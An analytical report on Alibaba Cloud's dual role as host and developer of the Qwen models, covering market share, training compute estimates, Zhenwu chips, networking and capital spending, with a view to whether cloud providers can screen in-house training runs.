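# Alibaba Cloud as both host and developer of the Qwen models

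## Alibaba, its cloud and the Qwen models

Alibaba Group is a Chinese technology company based in Hangzhou and listed in New York and Hong Kong. Most of its revenue comes from online shopping. The group also owns Alibaba Cloud, which rents computing power to other organisations, and it builds Qwen, a family of AI models. Qwen is the world's most downloaded family of open-weight models (models that anyone may download and run), according to *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

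Few companies both host and develop AI models at Alibaba Cloud's scale. Amazon and Microsoft run larger clouds, but for advanced models Amazon relies heavily on its investment in Anthropic and Microsoft relies on OpenAI. Google is the closest parallel. Geopolitechs' *Zhenwu AI chip and Alibaba's three-pillar AI stack*, an admiring analysis from early 2026, describes Google and Alibaba as basically the only companies in the world with strong chips, a strong cloud and strong models of their own. Hosting and developing models together is commercially attractive, but it complicates a safeguard that some policymakers want for advanced AI, under which cloud providers check who is using their computers and for what.

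### Hosts, developers and what a model needs

A cloud provider runs data centres and rents out the computers in them over the internet, charging customers for what they use. A host is any company that owns or operates the computers on which a model trains or runs, even if nobody pays to use them. A developer is the company that designs and trains the model. An in-house developer, such as Tongyi Lab, where Alibaba builds Qwen, belongs to the same corporate group as the host.

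Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine what it produces. The developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer a request. A large training run uses thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, whereas inference consists of many small jobs that a host can spread over many sites.

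Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Researchers often estimate it with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which a routing step sends each token through only a few of the model's many specialised blocks. The parameters that process any one token are called active parameters, and in these models they are a small part of the whole. Alibaba's newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 71 billion, or about 3%, are active per token, according to the Indian business newspaper Mint. By the rule of thumb, each training token takes roughly 430 billion operations. It would take about 34 times as many if every parameter were active. A model's total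 parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how much computation its host had to run to train it.

A model has open weights if its developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download and run. The developer then has no control over who hosts the model for inference, but the model must already have been trained on some host's machines.

### China's largest cloud, by most measures

Alibaba Cloud has more than five million customers and operates in 29 regions (groups of data centres in one area), according to Geopolitechs. On the broadest measure, it is China's largest cloud provider. In the latest quarterly figures, from Omdia's *Mainland China Cloud Infrastructure Spending Rises 26% in Q4 2025*, it had 37% of a $14.7 billion market, compared with 17% for Huawei Cloud and about 10% for Tencent Cloud. Its share was 33% in the first quarter of 2025, according to Canalys, now part of Omdia,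 and had risen to 36% by the third, according to Omdia.

Alibaba itself tends to quote a narrower figure. Alibaba Group's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) cites Omdia's estimate that the company held 38.1% of China's AI cloud market in 2025. A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *阿里雲火爆 市占第一名…去年衝上38%*, gives Omdia's breakdown of this 56.7 billion yuan market. About 69% was AI infrastructure, meaning rented chips, storage and networks. The remaining 31% was "models as a service", where customers pay to use or adapt a ready-made model. Omdia's measure of Alibaba Cloud's market share therefore includes what firms pay it to use Qwen.

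The consultancy Frost & Sullivan defines the market differently, adding a layer of software platforms between the infrastructure and the models, and calls it "full-stack AI cloud". Alibaba's share of this market was 40.1% in 2025, according to IT168's *沙利文全栈AI云服务报告：阿里云占比40.1%，超第二至第四名总和* (2026), and 42% in the first half of 2026, according to 金融界's *机构：阿里云占中国全栈AI云服务市场份额42%* (2026). Customers in this market spent 58.1 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, almost as much as in all of 2025.

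Omdia and Frost & Sullivan both put Alibaba first, with more than the next three providers combined, but the ranking below it depends a good deal on definitions. For 2025, Omdia had Volcano Engine, the cloud arm of TikTok's parent ByteDance, second with 20.4% and Baidu third with 9.4%. Frost & Sullivan had Baidu second with 16.6% and Volcano Engine third with 13.4%.

Gartner puts Alibaba Cloud's share of the Chinese market for renting basic computing infrastructure at 32.8%, according to China Innovation Watch's *Alibaba Cloud’s China IaaS share hits 32.8% on AI demand* (2026). IDC ranks it first in the Chinese market for language models sold as a service, with a 46.6% share, according to 华尔街见闻's *IDC：阿里云占中国大语言模型MaaS市场份额46.6%，位居第一*. In hybrid cloud, which joins a provider's cloud to systems that a customer keeps for itself, IDC ranked Huawei first, China Telecom second and Alibaba third in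 the second half of 2025, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸混合雲市場規模續擴大 華為領跑硬體、阿里雲軟體稱霸*.

| Market | Research firm and period | Alibaba Cloud | Leader or nearest rival | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, cloud infrastructure | Omdia, Q4 2025 | 37% | Huawei, 17% | Omdia |
| China, basic infrastructure only | Gartner, 2025 | 32.8% | – | China Innovation Watch |
| China, AI cloud | Omdia, 2025 | 38.1% | Volcano Engine, 20.4% | 聯合新聞網 |
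| China, full-stack AI cloud | Frost & Sullivan, first half of 2026 | 42% | Volcano Engine, under half of Alibaba's share | 金融界 |
| China, language models as a service | IDC, first half of 2026 | 46.6% | Zhipu, 10.6% | 华尔街见闻 |
| China, hybrid cloud | IDC, second half of 2025 | third place | Huawei | 聯合新聞網 |
| World, basic infrastructure only | Gartner, 2025 | 7.7%, fourth place | Amazon Web Services | China Innovation Watch |

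These figures are all shares of sales, so they may not include servers that Alibaba keeps for training Qwen. A 37% market share is good evidence that Alibaba is an important supplier to other organisations, but it is no evidence of how much computing power its own laboratories have.

### Qwen from 2023 to Qwen4-Max

Alibaba released its first open Qwen models in 2023, according to *حصة "علي بابا كلاود" في سوق خدمات البنية التحتية السحابية العالمية ترتفع*, a company text published by Zawya. The family's full Chinese name is Tongyi Qianwen. Releasing the models openly helped them spread. Geopolitechs reported that by early 2026 Qwen was among the most widely used foundation models in Chinese companies, and that Singapore's national AI programme had replaced Meta's Llama with it.

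Omdia noted Alibaba's launch of Qwen3.5 in its review of the market at the end of 2025. IT168 reported that by early July 2026 Alibaba had released two more models within about two months: Qwen3.7-Max, a flagship, and Qwen3.7-Plus, which handles images as well as text. Qwen3.8-Max followed in August, and by September the next generation was in training. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026.

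In August, Alibaba opened the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, then its flagship model with 2.4 trillion parameters, according to its June-quarter results. Qwen4-Max followed three months later and is the same total size, but Alibaba has kept its weights closed and has promised open weights only for smaller Qwen4 models.

It is less clear why Alibaba changed course, but two explanations in the press could both be true. The Straits Times connected the model's upgraded security measures with a run of incidents that had raised concern about open-weight models and cyberattacks, and noted similar steps by the Chinese developers Tencent and Moonshot. Mint gave a more commercial explanation, that a closed flagship lets Alibaba keep its best product to itself while the smaller models maintain its open-source following.

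Alibaba also built restrictions into the model by filtering some material on offensive hacking out of the training data and adding protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. It made these choices as the developer, before anyone used the model, and they do not depend on who hosts it. As the host, Alibaba can also see and refuse requests to Qwen4-Max, because the weights are closed and customers reach the model through Alibaba's own platforms, including QwenCloud and QwenStudio. By contrast, anyone with enough hardware can download the weights of Qwen3.8-Max and run it without Alibaba seeing the requests.

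It is uncertain how good Qwen4-Max is. Alibaba reported a score of 75.7 in coding evaluations, against 75.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and 74.2 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. It also reported that the average task on Work360, one of its benchmarks, cost $1.67, down from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max. Mint pointed out that nobody had independently verified the benchmark results. A half-point lead in a developer's own results is also weak evidence that its model is better. The download figures are better evidence of Qwen's importance, though they measure the reach of the open models and provide little information about the closed flagship.

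### One group, two reporting segments

In the June quarter of 2026, Alibaba reorganized its AI businesses into two segments. AI Cloud and Compute Services combines the Cloud Intelligence Group, which ran the cloud, with T-Head, the unit that designs Alibaba's Zhenwu AI chips. AI Labs and Applications combines the company's model laboratories, the consumer business behind the Qwen app, and QwenWork, an AI agent for office tasks. The first segment now hosts the Qwen models, and the second develops them.

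A reporting segment is a part of a listed company whose results the company publishes separately. Alibaba says it changed the presentation to reflect how its "chief operating decision maker", the accounting term for whoever divides resources among the segments, reviews the business. Outsiders can now see the revenue and losses of the laboratories and applications on a separate line.

Alibaba reports its laboratories and its cloud in different segments, but this does not separate the developer of the Qwen models from their host. The laboratories were moved from "All Others", a residual category that still includes a mapping service, a film and entertainment business and a games company, not from the cloud's accounts. A segment is also a unit of accounting, and does not stop managers in one from giving instructions to the other. Both segments answer to the same chief executive, Eddie Wu, and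 the same ten-member board, on which Wu also sits. A dispute between the cloud and the laboratories about a training run would ultimately go to people responsible for the success of both.

T-Head, Alibaba's chip designer, confidentially filed for a Hong Kong listing in November 2026, according to *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A listing would normally bring T-Head outside shareholders and fuller accounts, but it would not by itself separate the cloud that hosts Qwen from the laboratories that build it.

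### Three roles

Most of Alibaba Cloud's customers know it as a host. Alibaba reported in August that more than 650 external customers use Zhenwu chips through the cloud, and Geopolitechs' examples from earlier in the year include the electricity company State Grid, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the carmaker XPeng. AI developers are also customers, though Alibaba said in November that demand was broadening beyond AI labs to internet, automotive, finance and biotechnology firms, as Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Premarket After Q2 Earnings* reported. Because these customers are separate organisations from Alibaba, it can apply provider-side screening, which means asking who they are, looking into an unusually large job, and refusing it or reporting it to an authority.

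Alibaba also hosts its own laboratories. Geopolitechs reported that Zhenwu chips ran at scale inside Alibaba Cloud well before the public announcement and were already being used in both the training and inference of Qwen. The cloud segment also earns revenue from within the group. According to Alibaba Group, the segment's total revenue rose by 53% in the September quarter of 2026 while its revenue from external customers rose by 64%, and the two rates can differ only if some of the revenue comes from inside Alibaba. That internal revenue includes business from the shopping platforms, so it is not a measure of Qwen. Checking the identity of an in-house laboratory is pointless because the host already knows who it is. A useful check would have to examine what the laboratory is doing, and the staff who carried it out would be reporting on colleagues.

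Outside China, Alibaba can be the customer rather than the host. Alibaba Cloud has a substantial business in the rest of Asia, where Gartner ranked it second in Malaysia and Indonesia and third in Singapore for 2025, as TechNode Global reported, and Wu wants more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032. Where Alibaba rents that capacity from another company, the owner of the computers is the host, and a foreign government can require that owner to find out what its Chinese customer is doing.

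Provider-side screening depends on a host that is willing and able to examine its customer as an outsider. This is at least plausible when Alibaba rents computers to a carmaker, or when a data-centre owner in Malaysia rents them to Alibaba. It is hard to see how it holds when Alibaba Cloud hosts the training of Qwen, which it also develops. It is unclear how much of the safeguard remains in that case, and whether anything else could replace it.

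## How Qwen is trained and on whose computers

A large training run is hard for its host to overlook because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks, sends traffic between them in a regular pattern and writes very large files to storage every few hours. When Alibaba trains a flagship Qwen model, its cloud division supplies software that manages the run, and its chip unit supplies a growing share of the processors. How the training works matters for provider-side screening because it determines what a host can observe and what outsiders can work out without the host's help.

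### Pre-training and post-training

Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next token across a vast collection of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and reason through problems. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes in detail how Alibaba did this for the models it released in spring 2025. The largest, Qwen3-235B, has 235 billion parameters, with 22 billion of them active for each token.

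Alibaba first trained every Qwen3 model on more than 30 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, in sequences of 4,096 tokens, to give the models fluency and general knowledge. It then trained them on about 5 trillion tokens of better material, with more science, code, reasoning and synthetic text (text written by other models). The last stage used hundreds of billions of tokens in sequences eight times as long, so that the models could handle long documents. The team also ran many smaller experiments to predict the best settings for the main run, which required chips too but aren't included in a model's token count.

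The three stages add up to about 36 trillion tokens. Alibaba's earlier technical reports gave up to 3 trillion for the first Qwen models in 2023, 7 trillion for Qwen2 and 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. Alibaba also trained Qwen3-Max, its flagship of September 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date*, but made the model much larger, with over a trillion parameters.

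Post-training relies heavily on reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the computation therefore goes into generating answers, and the chips alternate between inference and training.

### Why one model needs so many chips

A mixture-of-experts model reduces computation more than it reduces memory use. Qwen4-Max uses only 71 billion parameters for each token, but the host has to keep all 2.4 trillion in memory because the next token may need different ones. In a common training set-up, each parameter takes about 16 bytes, which covers the weight, its latest correction and the running averages that guide later corrections. A model of this size therefore needs roughly 38 terabytes. An Nvidia H100, a standard training chip outside China, has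 80 gigabytes of memory, so Alibaba would need nearly 500 of them just to hold the model during training, not counting the memory needed to process the text.

Engineers divide the work of training in several ways at once. They put successive layers of the model on different chips and split the arithmetic within each layer. They also spread the specialised blocks of a mixture-of-experts model across many machines, so each token has to travel to the chips that hold the blocks it needs. They run several copies of this arrangement side by side and feed each copy different text.

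At the end of every training step, the copies of the model must combine their corrections before any of them can continue, so one slow link or faulty chip delays thousands of other chips. This is the main reason a company can't train a flagship model on spare machines scattered around an ordinary cloud, and why the network matters almost as much as the processors.

### The network

Alibaba engineers Qian, Xi, Cao and colleagues (2024) described their solution in *Alibaba HPN*, a paper presented at SIGCOMM, a leading conference on computer networks. They explained that ordinary cloud customers create huge numbers of small data flows, which average out, while a training job creates a few very large ones. Each server in their system holds eight GPUs (the processors that do most AI work), and a flow can suddenly fill a 400-gigabit-per-second connection.

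Conventional networks handle this pattern badly. A switch normally chooses among equally good routes by applying a fixed formula to each flow's address, which works well with millions of flows. With only a handful, two large flows can easily end up on the same cable while another goes unused. HPN (High-Performance Network) reduces the problem by using fewer layers of switches, so there are fewer points where large flows can be sent down the same cable. It connects about 15,000 GPUs with two layers, where a traditional design would need three.

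Its basic unit is a segment of about 1,000 GPUs connected through a single layer of switches. Qian and colleagues reported that 96.3% of Alibaba's production training jobs used no more GPUs than that. A run on 10,000 GPUs would therefore have been very unusual on Alibaba's cloud in 2024, and easy for the operator to notice.

HPN also connects each server to two separate access switches, so if one switch fails, the job slows down but doesn't stop. When the engineers moved a job using more than 2,300 GPUs from the previous network to HPN, it ran about 15% faster. These figures are from 2024 and concern Alibaba Cloud's training jobs in general. They are good evidence of the sort of system Alibaba had available for Qwen, but they don't show which machines trained any particular model.

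In May 2026 Alibaba introduced the Panjiu AL128, a "supernode", or group of servers whose chips are connected fast enough to work almost as one machine. It joins 128 of Alibaba's Zhenwu M890 chips through a switch that Alibaba designed, according to UDN's *布局AI代理需求 阿里巴巴推新一代真武晶片超節點伺服器* (2026). By the memory estimate above, training a 2.4-trillion-parameter model would still fill the memory of more than two of these supernodes, so Alibaba would need a wider network to connect them.

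### Storage, scheduling and recovery

Training requires a steady supply of text for the chips and somewhere to save progress. Alibaba Cloud uses a parallel file system, which lets thousands of machines read and write the same store at once. HPN carries storage traffic on a separate network from the one between GPUs, so that loading data doesn't delay the exchange of corrections.

Every few hours the system saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and everything else it needs to resume. If a machine fails, the job goes back to the last checkpoint and loses the work done since then. Qian and colleagues found that, before HPN, only about one connection in 1,750 failed in any month, but a cluster has so many connections that network faults alone would interrupt a large job once or twice a month.

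Alibaba Cloud manages the jobs through Lingjun, its service for renting large clusters of AI servers, and PAI (Platform for AI), the software developers use to prepare and run training. A scheduler assigns chips to each job and is meant to keep jobs from interfering with one another. Cao, Guan, Qian and colleagues (2024) designed one part of this system, *Crux*. When two jobs compete for the same network link, Crux gives priority to the one that would otherwise leave more computing power idle. It raised utilisation by 8.3% to 14.8% on a test system of 96 GPUs, and by up to 23% in simulations based on records of real jobs.

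The Qwen team uses PAI too. When it announced Qwen3-Max, it credited a PAI component with making pre-training 30% more efficient than for Qwen2.5-Max. The Decoder reported that new monitoring and recovery tools also cut the time lost to hardware failures to a fifth of the previous generation's. Alibaba didn't say how much time was lost before, so the saving could be a few percent of the whole run or much more.

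The scheduler has to track which account submitted a job, how many chips the job uses and how long it has been running. From the number of chips, their speed and the hours, the host can make a fair estimate of training compute without reading the training data. It can do this for a carmaker's job or for Qwen's, although a customer who spreads a run over several accounts would be harder to track.

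### Nvidia chips and Alibaba's replacements

Alibaba built its training capacity largely on Nvidia GPUs. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China, and Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions with slower connections between chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered about $1 billion of A800s for delivery that year and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. The United States barred those versions too in October 2023. Nvidia then offered China the H20, which has plenty of memory but less than a sixth of the H100's peak speed.

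Alibaba doesn't publish how many Nvidia chips it has. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is shrinking. It had about 40% of AI chip sales there in 2025, roughly the same as Huawei, and Bernstein Research projected that Nvidia's share would fall to about 8% in 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip* (2026). But one year's sales are a poor guide to which chips data centres are using, because GPUs last for several years.

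T-Head's Zhenwu chips are Alibaba's main alternative. The company made the Zhenwu 810E public in January 2026 and said it had already installed several clusters of 10,000 chips on its cloud. The M890 followed in May. T-Head claims that it is three times as fast as the 810E, and that the V900, unveiled in September, is three times as fast as the M890.

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth between chips | Largest supernode | Timing |
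|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhenwu 810E | 96 GB | 700 GB/s | – | Public since January 2026 |
| Zhenwu M890 | 144 GB | 800 GB/s | 128 chips | Launched May 2026 |
| Zhenwu V900 | 216 GB | 1,200 GB/s | More than 1,000 chips | Planned for early 2027 |
| Zhenwu J900 | – | – | – | Planned for the third quarter of 2028 |

The table does not list speed. Alibaba has not disclosed the V900's operations per second, power consumption, memory bandwidth or manufacturer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator* (2026). Wu calls the V900 the most powerful AI chip in China, but outsiders cannot check this. Huawei publishes much more about its competing Ascend 960DT, including a speed of 2 quadrillion operations a second at 8-bit precision and 288 GB of memory, according to TechRadar's *Alibaba wants to expand data center capacity past 20 GW by 2032*. The V900 has less memory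 and lower chip-to-chip bandwidth than the Ascend 960DT.

The V900's larger supernode may be its most important feature for training. A thousand of the chips would have about 216 terabytes of memory, more than enough to hold the training state of a model with 10 trillion parameters. At its September conference, Alibaba announced that Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 would have between 5 and 10 trillion parameters, according to Philstar's *Alibaba unveils roadmap on full-stack AI strategy* (2026).

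Alibaba also says that V900 clusters can grow to 500,000 chips. This is probably a design limit rather than a system anyone has built, as TechRadar noted. T-Head had shipped only about 560,000 Zhenwu chips by May 2026, and most of those must have been older, slower models, since the M890 came out that month. The research firm IDC put shipments slightly higher, at more than 600,000 by the end of March, second in China to Huawei's Ascend, according to UDN.

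Wu said in May that outside customers used more than 60% of the computing power of T-Head's chips, according to Sing Tao Headline's *阿里AI战略强攻MaaS 吴泳铭料今年相关年化经常收入破300亿 客户接受Token加价* (2026). If the chips are divided in about the same proportion, Alibaba would have up to 220,000 of the 560,000 for its own use. That would be plenty for a large training run, but its shopping sites, the Qwen app and the rest of the company also need them.

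#### When the V900 will arrive

Alibaba's May roadmap scheduled the V900 for release in the third quarter of 2027. In September, the company moved mass production and commercial release forward to the first quarter. Wu discussed the schedule on an earnings call on 19 November, but reports of what he said differ. According to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*, both the V900 and the J900 will enter mass production in 2027. The Hong Kong news site HK01, in *阿里巴巴業績會｜擬下調算力目標及資本開支* (2026), reported him as saying that the two chips would reach large-scale production over 2027 and 2028.

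HK01's version is more consistent with a J900 due in the third quarter of 2028. For the V900, the newest company statement supports 2027, and the first quarter is still the most precise date Alibaba has given. Either way, the V900 was not in mass production when Alibaba trained Qwen4-Max.

### What Zhenwu does for Qwen

There is good evidence that finished Qwen models run on Alibaba's Zhenwu chips, reasonable evidence that Alibaba uses the chips for some of the training, and no evidence that it has trained a flagship Qwen model entirely on them. Coverage of the chips often fails to distinguish between these three claims.

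Wu told investors in November that Bailian, the platform through which customers pay to use Qwen and other models, already provides inference on Chinese chips, according to ITHome's *阿里巴巴 CEO 吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥芯片训练下一代模型* (2026). He said only that the chips were "domestic", but they probably include T-Head's, since Alibaba makes hundreds of thousands of these processors and has little reason to leave them out of its own service. Inference is also easier than training to move to a new chip, because one supernode or less can answer a request and a failure affects only a few users.

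On training, Geopolitechs reported early in 2026 that Alibaba was already using Zhenwu for Qwen. Alibaba (2026) said T-Head's GPUs support training, fine-tuning and inference, without tying them to a particular model. On the November call, Wu said the Qwen team was already training its next-generation model on T-Head chips.

This is the best evidence that Zhenwu helps to train Qwen. Wu is the chief executive of a listed company and was speaking to investors, so he had reason to be careful. But it is unclear which model he meant. Alibaba had released Qwen4-Max three days earlier, so "next-generation" most naturally refers to its successor, but he could have meant the Qwen4 series as a whole. He also didn't say how much of the training used the chips. A team could truthfully say it was training on T-Head chips if it used them only for post-training or for smaller versions and did the main pre-training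 run on Nvidia hardware.

An earlier report has the same ambiguity. Global Times wrote in September that M890 supernodes had "supported" Qwen3.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, which could mean that they were used to train the models or only to run them.

No public evidence shows that Alibaba has trained a flagship wholly on Zhenwu, and Wu's forecasts suggest that it hasn't. HK01 reported that he expected T-Head chips to do most of Alibaba's model training in 2027 and 2028. He added that in future the great majority of models, whether from Alibaba, its partners or its customers, would be trained entirely on Chinese chips. If Alibaba already had such a flagship, its chief executive would surely have mentioned it, especially as T-Head was preparing to sell shares.

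Supply shortages partly explain the delay. Wu said in September that they were limiting how quickly Alibaba could expand its computing infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware. In November he said that the expansion planned for 2027 and 2028 would make the pace of model development "more controllable", Global Times reported. He was in effect admitting that a lack of chips currently partly determines when new Qwen models appear.

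Alibaba has also used Qwen models to work on chips and cloud systems. Alibaba says that Qwen3.7-Max spent 35 hours writing and tuning low-level software for the M890, a chip that was new to the model, and made the software ten times as fast as the official version, UDN reported. Qwen3.8-Max worked for more than 60 hours on a component that carries data around a chip and reduced its area by 42%, according to Philstar. *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards* (Singh, 2026) reports that Alibaba also tested Qwen4-Max on scheduling cloud resources. Nobody outside the company has confirmed these results. If they are even roughly right, Qwen models are starting to help build and run Alibaba Cloud's equipment, which makes the company's roles as developer and host harder to separate in practice.

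### How long a flagship run takes

Alibaba doesn't publish how much computation its training runs use, but the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter for each training token gives a rough estimate. Processing a token takes two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter contributed to the error takes about four more.

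For Qwen3-235B, Alibaba has published both of the numbers that the formula needs:

6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

For Qwen4-Max only the 71 billion active parameters are public. If we assume 40 trillion tokens, a little more than for Qwen3, the result is:

6 × 71 billion × 40 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The figure of 40 trillion tokens is an assumption, and Alibaba's actual count should replace it if the company publishes one. The estimate is proportional to the token count, so 20 trillion tokens would halve it.

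We need the chips' speed and their utilisation to convert operations into days of training. Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into useful work, and it never reaches 100% in training because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

| | 10,000 Nvidia H100s | 10,000 Nvidia H20s |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per chip (16-bit) | 989 trillion operations/s | 148 trillion operations/s |
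| Assumed utilisation | 40% | 35% |
| Useful speed of the cluster | 4.0 × 10¹⁸ operations/s | 5.2 × 10¹⁷ operations/s |
| Time for Qwen3-235B | 14 days | 106 days |
| Time for Qwen4-Max, assuming 40 trillion tokens | 50 days | 380 days |

These utilisation rates are realistic. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) states that pre-training a model with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.66 million hours of H800 time. By the same formula, this is about 35% of the chip's 16-bit speed. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic at 8-bit precision, which can double the peak speed of these chips. If Alibaba does the same, it might finish sooner than the table suggests.

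The H20 column shows how much the export controls can slow a Chinese developer's training. A 380-day run ending with the preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November 2026 would have had to begin in October 2025, only about a month after Qwen3-Max came out. Alibaba is unlikely to have settled its flagship's design that early and left it unchanged for a year. It probably used several times as many chips, or faster ones, or a mixture. With 50,000 H20s at the same utilisation, the run would take about 76 days, although a cluster of that size is harder to keep busy.

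We can't make the same calculation for Zhenwu, because T-Head hasn't published its speed. The V900 should be about nine times as fast as the 810E ("three times" multiplied by "three times"), but we can't convert that into a speed without a figure for the 810E.

A newer and better model doesn't always take more computing power to train. Qwen4-Max activates 25% fewer parameters than Qwen3.8-Max, according to Singh, which implies about 95 billion for the older model. Training Qwen3.8-Max on the same 40 trillion tokens would have taken around 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third more than its successor. This saving won't last if Alibaba carries out its plans. If a 10-trillion-parameter Qwen 5 activated the same 3% of its parameters, training it on 40 trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or nearly seven months on 10,000 H100s.

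All of these estimates leave out reinforcement learning, preliminary experiments and any failed runs, so they are best read as estimates of pre-training alone. The omission used to be fairly small, but it is hard to know how large it has become. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* put reinforcement learning for a small model with 8 billion parameters at 17,920 GPU hours, which 10,000 chips could finish in under two hours. Scaling this figure up to a flagship in 2026 would be wrong. Alibaba says that Qwen3.8-Max spent more than a month improving itself in automated runs, Philstar reported. According to Alibaba, the model designed experiments, checked data and diagnosed errors over 33 cycles, and raised its score on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis from 40 to 45. Alibaba hasn't said how much computing power those runs used.

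### What Alibaba does not disclose

Alibaba has become less open about training as its models have become more important. It published the token count and training stages for Qwen3, but according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026), it had issued no technical report or model card for Qwen4-Max at launch. Commercial secrecy is one obvious reason. Export controls are another, since US officials would be interested in which chips Alibaba used to train a flagship model.

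Alibaba has not disclosed the number or type of chips it used to train any flagship Qwen model. Its shipment totals and cluster limits show what it might have used, but not what any particular run used. Chinese developers can publish such figures, as DeepSeek did when it reported the type of chip, the size of the cluster (2,048 H800s) and the total hours. Those details are enough for anyone to check its account of the training.

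Alibaba does not say where it trains its flagship models, although the press has reported that some Qwen training took place in South-East Asia. The location determines which government could ask the operator for records or require it to report a training run.

The split between owned and leased machines is also unknown. If Alibaba leased some of the machines used to train a flagship model, their owner may have separate records of which chips were used, for how many hours and by which customer, but an outsider can't tell from the finished model whether such records exist.

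## The spending pledges and how much of the capacity serves Qwen

Alibaba doesn't say how many chips it used to train any flagship Qwen model, but as a listed company it has to publish what it spends and earns, and its executives talk fairly freely about future investment. These figures give a good idea of how fast Alibaba's computing capacity is growing, but show much less clearly how much of it Alibaba's own laboratories use.

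### What Alibaba has promised

News reports often mix up what Alibaba has pledged to spend, what it is considering spending and what it has spent. A pledge is a sum the company has publicly committed to spend. A plan under consideration is a figure that executives or the press have mentioned but the company hasn't adopted. Money spent is the capital expenditure in its published results, which covers long-lived assets such as data centres, servers and chips.

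In February 2025, Alibaba made its main pledge, to invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. This was more than it had spent on them in the previous ten years, according to *Alibaba to Invest RMB380 billion in AI and Cloud Infrastructure*, an article on Alizila, the company's own news site.

In November 2025 Alibaba said that its spending might exceed 380 billion yuan over the three years, depending on supplies and demand, according to Quartr's *Alibaba Group (BABA) Q2 2026 earnings summary*. In January 2026 the press reported that it was considering 480 billion, but Alibaba doesn't seem to have adopted that figure. In November 2026 Yuan Zhiming, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud's international business, still gave 380 billion as the target for 2025 to 2027, according to *阿里雲* (2026), from the Hong Kong news service etnet.

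In May 2026 Wu said that spending would exceed the 380 billion. Reports differ on whether he meant within three years or five. Three years is more likely, because cash.ch's *Chinesischer KI-Boom* describes him as saying that spending would exceed the original targets, and the original target was for three years. Five years matches Yuan's prediction in November, reported in HK01's *阿里雲估AI開支將超3800億 擴展在港數據中心* (2026), that investment over the next five years would be far above 380 billion.

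The difference matters because a promise to exceed 380 billion yuan in five years would be easy to keep. Alibaba's capital expenditure was 126.1 billion yuan in the fiscal year to March 2026, so five years at that rate would total about 630 billion.

| Date | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | At least 380 billion yuan over three years | Pledge |
| November 2025 | Possibly more than 380 billion over three years | Under consideration |
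| January 2026 | 480 billion yuan | Press report of a plan under consideration |
| May 2026 | More than 380 billion yuan | Wu's forecast; reports differ on the period |
| September 2026 | More than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032 | Capacity target, which Alibaba may now lower |
| November 2026 | Far more than 380 billion yuan over the next five years | Yuan's forecast |

### What Alibaba has spent

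Alibaba spent 67.7 billion yuan in the June quarter of 2026 and 50.5 billion in the September quarter. With the previous fiscal year's spending, the total is about 244 billion yuan over six quarters. If the three-year pledge period began in April 2025, Alibaba had spent 64% of the pledge by the halfway point.

Alibaba has not published a start date, but Yuan's reference to 2025–27 suggests that the period may have begun in January 2025, in which case the total should include one more quarter. Alibaba's finance chief, Toby Xu, said the company had spent about 120 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure in the four quarters to September 2025. Group capital expenditure was about 70 billion in the last two quarters, which leaves roughly 50 billion for the first two, or 25 billion each. Adding 25 billion would bring the total to about 269 billion, or 71% of the pledge with 58% of the period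 gone.

Alibaba is ahead of schedule on either count. It needs to spend another 136 billion yuan to reach 380 billion, and at the September quarter's rate it would do so by mid-2027. Continuing at that rate until March 2028 would bring the three-year total to about 547 billion, which also exceeds the 480 billion that the press reported. Alibaba could therefore cut its spending sharply and still keep its pledge.

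These percentages are approximate because Alibaba hasn't published a list of what counts. Its capital expenditure figures cover the whole group, including shops and warehouses as well as data centres. They probably give a fair picture of the trend, since the company attributes the recent increases to AI infrastructure, but some of the 244 billion yuan is unrelated to AI.

Capital expenditure also leaves out some of Alibaba's computing capacity, because companies normally record rent for data centres as a running cost. According to etnet, Yuan said that Alibaba mostly rents its capacity overseas and mostly builds its own in China. The spending figures are therefore a better guide to its capacity in China than abroad.

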